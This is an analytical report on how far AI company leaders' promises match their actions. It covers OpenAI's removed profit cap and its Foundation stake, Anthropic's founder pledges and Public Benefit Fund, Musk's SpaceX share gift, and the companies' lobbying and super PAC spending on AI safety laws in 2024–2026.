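| OpenAI's reported offer of 2026 | 5 per cent once, voluntarily | About $43 billion |
| Sanders's bill | 50 per cent once, by law | $426 billion |

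Two years of the tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken as much as OpenAI offered in 2026. It would have taken about 22 per cent of the company after ten years and about half after a little under 30. So Altman once favoured a compulsory transfer that would eventually have been very large. He may object to Sanders's version because of its speed, or because Sanders wanted the public to have decision-making power.

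Two facts count in Altman's favour. First, he had been suggesting a government stake to the Trump administration since early 2025, more than a year before Sanders announced his bill, so he did not invent the idea to head off the bill. Semafor reported that he had in mind a mixture of Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and the new federal investment accounts for children. Second, the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, so Altman could have won praise for endorsing it with little risk of having to pay. His refusal is mild evidence that he told Sanders what he really thought.

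The voluntary version was still much cheaper, and Altman floated the idea that every leading AI company should give 5 per cent, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Fortune, citing a person close to Anthropic, reported that the company was not discussing a gift of shares with the administration in early June. Anthropic's framework, published the following day, nevertheless listed equity sharing among the possible responses to extreme unemployment.

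People can oppose the bill for reasons other than money. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Lichtenberg pointed out that a stake in companies with huge losses could turn into a bailout. Leaders who share these worries could still support a large cash tax, which would give the government no control over the companies and no exposure to their losses.

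### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires a one-time tax of 5 per cent of most of their wealth, including their ownership of companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The vote came after opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*).

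Amodei would have owed about $950 million on a $19 billion stake if he was liable as a California resident. The opponents' entire campaign cost less than half of that. Fighting the tax was much cheaper than paying it, which weakens the self-interested case he made to billionaires in January, that refusing a good tax would bring them a worse one. Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax harder to enact, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

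The $378 million is a total, so an observer would need Altman's, Musk's and Amodei's own donations and statements to tell what each thought of the tax. The clearest responses came from people around the AI companies. The Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin reportedly took steps to cut ties with the state. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, compared the tax's supporters to a "junkie" after a one-time fix.

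As an alternative to the California tax, Khosla wanted the federal government to tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and use the money to abolish income tax for people earning under $100,000. This would cost investors like him a lot, and there is a reasonable argument for preferring it, since billionaires can leave California much more easily than the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom, who is not a billionaire, also opposed the state tax. But the California tax was on the ballot, while no federal bill like the one Khosla wanted was close to a vote, so supporting one cost him nothing.

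California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires' assets, but approved a tax on high incomes the same day, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), so opposing the asset tax did not necessarily mean opposing all taxes on the rich. The income tax matters less to founders, whose wealth is mostly in unsold shares. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, by which time Anthropic's founders will have had two years to sell shares.

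## How binding are the promises to give away company shares and profits?

An AI leader can support a tax for years without paying anything, because only a legislature can impose it, but owners can give away shares or profits whenever they like. OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk have all promised to do so, but Hassabis has not.

How binding such a promise is depends on who can revoke it, who can enforce it, when it pays out, who chooses the recipients, and what the giver keeps. A company that chooses the recipients can direct the money to causes that also help its business, and a donor can give away money while keeping the power that usually comes with it. The table applies these tests to the main promises, including one that OpenAI has already withdrawn.

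| Promise | Who can revoke it | Who can enforce it | When it pays | Who chooses recipients | What the giver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | OpenAI, which did so | The non-profit and state attorneys general | After investors reach their limits | The non-profit's board | All profits below the limits |
| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | Nobody at the company | State attorneys general | When the Foundation spends | The Foundation's board | Influence, since the two boards overlap |
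| Anthropic founders' 80 per cent | Each founder | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No public date | Each founder | A fifth of the shares, and the deciding votes |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | When Anthropic decides | Anthropic | The shares, until it gives them away |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Musk | Nobody | 2027 | Nobody, since every American child qualifies | Nearly all his shares, and perhaps a tax deduction |

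### The cap on OpenAI's profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and within a few years it wanted more computing power than donations would buy. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, and any returns above the limits would go to the non-profit.

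An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns suited the problem that AI leaders describe, because it would take nothing from investors unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, when machines might also be doing much of the paid work. But a hundredfold return looked remote in 2019, so a founder who did not intend to share a fortune could have accepted the cap almost as readily as one who did. Adopting it was therefore weak evidence of a founder's intentions.

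OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. Press reports in 2023 described a plan to raise the limits by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have doubled them about every four years. In May 2025 Altman told staff that a cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but no longer did because there were many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing for the change. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, before it had sent the non-profit any money.

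Altman's reason has some merit, since a company with several strong rivals is less likely to earn hundredfold returns. But investors insisted on removing the cap, which suggests they thought it might one day limit their returns. If hundredfold returns were very unlikely, the cap would have cost them little.

### What the non-profit received instead

Under the new arrangement, everyone holds ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Whether the public gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. Suppose the old limits for all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure.

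| Total paid to owners over time | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares are better for the non-profit in every case below about $1.35 trillion, and a charity could reasonably prefer them. The cap was better only if OpenAI became extremely rich, which is when the public would have had the most use for the money. The table leaves out two ways the Foundation's stake can change. The Foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would restore part of what it gave up. Its percentage also shrinks each time OpenAI sells new shares to investors.

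The shares bind OpenAI more tightly than the cap did. They already belong to a charity, so neither Altman nor the investors can take them back, and state attorneys general can go to court if the charity misuses them. In Quek's terms, the company has sunk this cost, whereas the cap was a promise about profits that did not yet exist. The Foundation's spending is less settled. It pledged $25 billion, about 19 per cent of the stake's initial value, for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, but OpenAI gave no deadline for spending it.

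The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have sued to stop the restructuring, but they agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee at the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

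A year later, advocates who had opposed the deal graded OpenAI on these conditions in the *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". OpenAI had needed one more independent director, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on the Foundation's board. The two bank executives who joined in July 2026 also sit on the company's board.

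The critics called the appointment a public relations move because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety procedures, but the deadline explains the timing equally well. Whatever the motive, OpenAI met this condition, which specified a number and a date. The condition that the Foundation properly staff and resource its safety committee specified neither, and a year later the two sides could still argue about it. Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can do the committee's work.

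The overlap between the boards is a weakness, because nine people have to represent both a charity and investors whose interests may conflict with the charity's. If the company wanted to buy back the Foundation's shares cheaply, or steer the Foundation's grants towards the company's customers, the same people would represent both sides. No one has shown that either has happened.

It is hard to establish what Altman himself would give up. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, so the shares he has offered to the public would come from other owners. His own stakes are in about nine companies that trade with OpenAI, and the *OpenAI Report Card* values them at more than $2 billion. One is the chip maker Cerebras, in which Brockman and another OpenAI director also hold shares. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement in California.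 If OpenAI overpaid such a supplier, money would move from a company partly owned by a charity to that company's directors. The stakes do not prove that this happened, but they let Altman profit from OpenAI's growth in a way that no promise about OpenAI's own shares would affect.

### Anthropic's founders and the votes they keep

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 a share that investors paid in November. A founder who honoured the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Together, the seven would give away around $112 billion.

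These are very large gifts, and nothing publicly known obliges the founders to make them. The founders can also choose the recipients and the date. They have had little opportunity to give so far, because existing shareholders received only about $2 billion of the nearly $120 billion raised in the share sale, as Zinner (2026) calculated from the prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Almost all of the founders' wealth is still in shares.

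In most companies such a gift would also give away voting power. The founders together hold roughly a tenth of Anthropic's shares. With one vote per share, giving away 80 per cent of those would leave them with about 2 per cent of the votes. Anthropic avoided this by creating a single share, called Class F, which belongs to a company the founders jointly own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters and has no claim on profits. Selling more ordinary shares does not dilute it. Lichtenberg pointed out that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still have a say over this controlling vote.

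The founders have to use that vote together. If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes follow the ordinary shareholders' vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, limits the founders' control. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust nominates the seventh, who needs the approval of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told her that trustees who disagreed with the directors might not be able to remove a majority of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic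 Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and the employees could overrule the trust if they acted together.

Anthropic defends the arrangement in a draft of the filing that Reuters obtained, saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). This is a serious argument, because if tests showed that a new model was dangerous, ordinary shareholders might vote out directors who delayed it, and the founders' majority protects against that. Founder control is also common. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, so the founders' wish to keep control is weak evidence of what they want it for.

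Keeping the 80 per cent pledge would be good evidence against greed, because a founder who mainly wanted to be rich would dislike it. But the special share lets a founder keep making the decisions, so one who mainly wanted to decide how the world gets AI could keep the pledge and give up little he cares about. The pledge therefore doesn't address worries about how a few people will use very powerful technology.

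A company may also want to get rid of a guardian that has real power over it. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract gave an independent board responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) put the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, though an unpopular bid for another company also hurt the shares in that period. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, having only "informed" the independent board, and then spun off its ice cream business. The board's ability to impose costs on its owner suggests that its powers were worth something, but they did not last. The trust at Anthropic and the Foundation at OpenAI hold stronger formal rights, including the right to choose directors. Neither has yet used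 those rights against its company in a way that cost a lot of money.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its prospectus, Anthropic announced a fund of its own in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5 per cent of its shares, subject to approval by stockholders. The board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each step counts from that baseline, a tripling in value would pass four steps and allow the board to add up to 8 per cent more.

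Three days after the announcement, stockholders had not yet approved the plan and Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). By 26 October the company had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, as Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus. The stockholders had presumably approved the plan by then, although his report does not mention a vote. At $83 a share, the stake was worth about $70 billion. The shares belong to a class that normally carries no votes.

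Anthropic owns the fund outright through a limited liability company, which matters more than the fund's size. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Who will Anthropic and Elon Musk's philanthropic plans benefit?* (2026) that the fund does not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. US charitable foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be about $3.5 billion on a $70 billion endowment.

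The fund has not yet cost the other shareholders anything either. While a subsidiary holds shares in its parent company, the other shareholders still own the whole company between them, because they also own the subsidiary. Their stakes shrink only when the fund sells shares or gives them away. Creating the fund was therefore close to announcing that Anthropic might issue more shares for good causes in future. It will become costly when the first large block of shares leaves the fund.

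Anthropic says it chose this form so that it can switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits or payments straight to particular groups of people. It gave the example of workers who lose out to AI, and said it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. It also ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political donations. These reasons are sensible, since a traditional foundation would struggle to pay cash to millions of people who are not poor, and American law limits how much of one business a private foundation can own together with insiders. But a company planning to keep the money would give the same reasons and benefit just as much from the flexibility.

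Anthropic could have bound itself while keeping most of that flexibility, for example by setting a minimum annual payment or giving the trust the power to block any return of the shares to the company. The fund may still adopt such rules, which would be better evidence of commitment than enlarging the fund.

By the company's count, all the pledges together come to roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares. The founders' pledge of 80 per cent accounts for about 8 percentage points and the fund for 5, and the rest presumably comes from employees and other earlier pledges. The total combines separate promises, some of which depend on individuals and some on the board, and the public has no control over any of them.

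Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds a little protection, because Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors neglect the company's public purpose. In a listed company, shareholders with $2 million of stock can bring a case. The people the purpose is meant to help cannot sue unless they own enough shares. Ortutay recalled that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose has some legal force, but a court would find it hard to say when a company had failed to benefit humanity.

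### A SpaceX share for every American child

On the day Anthropic's fund appeared, Musk urged the company to give the shares directly to the public, then pledged to give one SpaceX share to every child in the United States in 2027. Anthropic did not say whether its fund would distribute shares directly, according to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026).

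Ray Madoff, a professor at Boston College Law School, told Marketplace that the gift would be worth roughly $10 billion at about $150 a share. Making it through a charitable vehicle could save Musk about $7 billion in tax, because donors of shares can deduct their market value from taxable income and never pay capital gains tax on their growth. The gift would then cost him about $3 billion, and other taxpayers would in effect cover the rest. The $7 billion is probably near the upper end, since the law limits such deductions each year to a fraction of the donor's income, and Musk would need a very large income to use them all.

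Madoff thought that Musk and SpaceX would gain more from the plan than any of the children. A $150 share does little for a family, and even if it grew 7 per cent a year, a newborn's share would be worth only about $500 when the child turned 18. The whole gift would be less than 1 per cent of SpaceX's value after the merger with xAI.

By some of the five tests, however, Musk's promise is the best of the group. It names the recipients, the amount and the year, so nobody can steer the shares to favoured causes. Parents will also know, without legal advice, whether they have received the shares by January 2028. Embarrassment would be some penalty for failing to deliver, although Musk has missed many public deadlines without obvious harm to his companies. No later step towards the gift appears to have been reported, but little can be concluded from this because the gift is not yet due.

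The promise is also cheap enough that a selfish person might well keep it. Spending $3 billion would win goodwill from tens of millions of families, many of whom vote, in a year when politicians are debating taxes on fortunes like Musk's. Keeping the promise would show that he does what he says when the cost is modest, but not that he would accept the large, permanent payments he has asked the Treasury to make.

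### What other wealthy donors have done

The best available record of such promises comes from the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give away more than half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment that no court can enforce. Musk signed in 2012 and Altman in 2024.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, followed up the signatories in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the Americans who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283 per cent, or 166 per cent after inflation. The institute found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signatories who had already given away enough to meet the pledge. Of the 22 signatories who had died, eight had met it.

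The figures for living signatories are weaker evidence than they look, because the pledge allows people to wait until they die. Someone who has given away 10 per cent by the age of 60 has not broken the pledge. The 22 deceased signatories are a fairer test, and about 36 per cent of them kept their word. With a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20 and 57 per cent. The institute campaigns against extreme wealth, which is a reason to check its count but does not make the count wrong.

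An observer with no other information might therefore start from a chance of about one in three that a billionaire will keep a pledge. Anthropic's founders promised more than the Giving Pledge asks, which makes their promise harder to keep. But they made it publicly and as a group, and a founder who backed out would face six colleagues who had not. Many of their employees also seem to care about such gifts. On balance, these considerations probably raise the estimate, though nobody can say by how much.

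A donor can grow richer without stalling on a pledge. Suppose that a founder gives away a tenth of his remaining shares every year while the share price rises by 20 per cent a year. After 15 years he has given away 79 per cent of his original shares, almost enough to meet an 80 per cent pledge, yet those he still holds are worth more than three times what he started with. A pledge of shares can therefore differ greatly from a pledge of wealth. Lichtenberg describes the founders' pledge as covering 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, while Ortutay describes it as 80 per cent of their wealth. The difference also matters because outsiders can count shares far more easily than they can measure a person's total wealth.

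The share sale makes that count easier. Directors and senior executives of companies listed in the United States must report gifts of their shares within two business days, so Dario and Daniela Amodei's gifts should become public soon after they make them. But a reported gift can go to the donor's own foundation. About 80 per cent of the estimated $206 billion that the original signatories of the Giving Pledge had given away went to private foundations, which can hold most of the money for decades. Checking on Anthropic's founders will therefore mean following the shares to whoever spends the money.

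## Do AI companies lobby for the regulation their leaders ask for?

Legislatures keep records of who supported, opposed or tried to change a bill, so a leader's call for regulation is easier to check than a promise to give away shares. The records are incomplete, because companies also lobby in private and through trade associations. Readers can still use them to compare what AI leaders asked for in general with what their companies did when a particular bill would have regulated them.

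### What Altman asked the Senate for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also suggested independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release.

A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, because the risk depended on how people used them. The high-risk label would have brought legal duties on transparency and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave such models a shorter list of duties, but Google and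 Microsoft had lobbied on the same point, so the result cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

These two positions can be reconciled. Altman's licence was aimed mainly at more capable models that nobody had built yet, while the European label would have covered a product OpenAI was already selling. Someone could hold both views because they worried only about future systems, or because they were happy to be regulated later but not now.

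Altman's next change of position is harder to explain away. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. A test that a model must pass before release is a form of approval, unless the companies grade the tests themselves. He may have had a good reason to change his mind, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model that January. But an administration that disliked AI rules had also taken office, and an opportunist would have changed his position too.

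By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking for mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass national safety requirements before it adjourned. He wrote that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies with the most capable systems. That limit is consistent with 2023, when Altman also wanted to spare small developers.

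### The state laws

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It reached further than later laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, it would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

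OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the risks of frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalize a company before any harm had happened, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of them. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Musk posted that California should "probably" pass it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

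A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it penalizes false statements. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing.

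In an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's Lehane asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had a federal agreement, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

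There is a fair argument for this, since filing the same report twice does not make anyone safer. But the federal agreements were voluntary, and California could not have enforced either one. OpenAI's best-documented request before Newsom signed SB 53 was for a way around it. The company welcomed the law after he signed it, and Lehane now lists it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported".

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed that June would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that provision removed before she signed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticized the June version as too broad and as a risk to smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the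 final version.

OpenAI then extended its support to an Illinois law that requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York had required. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts the result. He also warned states against "policy creep" and told them to leave national security risks to federal experts.

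In September he endorsed four more California bills and made an unusual admission, that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. An insincere company would rather not draw attention to its earlier position, so the admission is mildly to OpenAI's credit. The bills themselves would cost it little:

| Bill | What it would require | Who would mainly bear the duty |
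|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for approving independent assessors of AI risk | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | The auditors |
| AB 1864 | Screening of orders for synthetic genes | Gene-synthesis companies |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Companies that offer such chatbots |

Only SB 1119 would clearly put new duties on companies like OpenAI. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could no longer affect votes there, but it could still influence Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage.

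In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Its witness, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". This support counts slightly against OpenAI, because such a limit is worth more to a company that plans to be less careful, though a careful company might also reasonably fear unlimited lawsuits over a criminal's use of its model.

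### Overriding the states

Companies that call for one national standard usually also want federal law to override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Whether this strengthens or weakens regulation depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed the Senate to agree. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt". The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

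The proposals of 2026 offered more in exchange. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told reporters that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's requirement to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, which bears on the leaders' warnings about jobs. Lehane called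 the draft a productive step and thought many of its provisions deserved support.

The White House was discussing a deal in which Congress would override some state AI laws in return for child-safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). The deal had no agreed text that month.

On 23 July Obernolte and five cosponsors, including Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with lighter duties for smaller developers. The sponsors said uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

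OpenAI backed this bill less fully than some headlines suggested. Lehane told lawmakers in September that the company supported parts of it, in particular the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was still the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside audits. Around the same time, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another safety bill, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately to act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals.

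Anthropic asked for more regulation than any of these bills contained. In July, Anthropic (2026) repeated its call for governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models. It also wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that unsafe practices should bring civil penalties. Altman proposed a similar power to block releases in 2023 and rejected it in 2025. No bill near a vote included such a power, so Anthropic has not yet had to give anything up by asking for it.

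The table shows the main positions, with a dash where a company has no well-documented position of its own. It includes the EU code, which is not a bill, because it is the one measure on which all six companies had to decide publicly.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | — | Musk supported |
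| Ten-year ban on state laws (2025) | Sought relief from state laws | Opposed the ban | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | — |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | xAI signed only the safety chapter |
| SB 53 (2025) | Sought an easier way to comply, later said it had supported the law | Endorsed | — | Lobbied against | — | — |
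| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version | Criticized an early version, supported the final one | — | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Supports parts | — | — | — | — | — |

Trade associations partly explain the dashes. The Chamber of Progress, whose backers include Google, campaigned against SB 1047. Through an association like this, a member can oppose a bill without signing a letter itself.

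### The super PACs

AI money went into two networks of super PACs in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the second network, opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard comes with it.

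Andreessen and his firm's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Amodei gave $1 million of his own, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

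Anthropic said that nobody could use its $40 million to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction has a limited effect, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. Anthropic employees can also each give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, the staff's conventional political action committee.

In June, the two networks spent on opposite sides of the Democratic primary for a New York House seat. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, over 40 per cent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

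OpenAI says that it supported the RAISE Act, but its president was a leading donor to a group that spent millions trying to keep the law's co-author out of Congress. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lehane, who signs OpenAI's appeals for mandatory rules, helped found the group.

In OpenAI's defence, the money was Brockman's own, and Bores had wanted a stricter law than the one OpenAI supported. Someone could also like a law and still think its author would make a bad member of Congress. But according to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future wanted to override state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that states should keep legislating until Congress acts. Someone who wanted what Lehane asked for in September 2026 would have been unlikely to donate to Leading the Future.

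Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to make a second $25 million gift, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had pressed him to stop, so the decision is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about policy. Two months later he co-wrote the statement asking companies to agree on limits.

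### What the money bought

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a reported $100 million or more and planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, had a little over $20 million left, and had received no new donations in the latest quarter. The money spent and the money left add up to about half of the launch figure. Some of the rest may have gone through groups that disclose less, but much of it was probably pledged and never paid, like Brockman's second gift.

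Its method came from Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent some of it to punish opponents and held the rest as a threat to everyone else. This works only if voters don't mind where the money comes from, and by autumn they did mind. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

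In the largest exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, so the results are poor evidence about what AI money can do in an ordinary year. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

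By then the spending no longer closely followed the donors' stated aims. Leading the Future put $200,000 behind Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Inferring the donors' beliefs from Moran's views would have been a mistake, because the group was probably buying goodwill from likely winners.

The newer companies' lobbying budgets were much smaller than these gifts. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Brockman's first gift to Leading the Future was about 14 times that 2024 total. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. Companies must list the bills they lobbied on in their official filings but not which side they took, so the filings don't show whether a company lobbied for the regulation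 its leader wanted.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a testing body modelled on the stockbrokers' Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The body would also slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Its power would depend on who ran it and whether it could stop a company from releasing a model.

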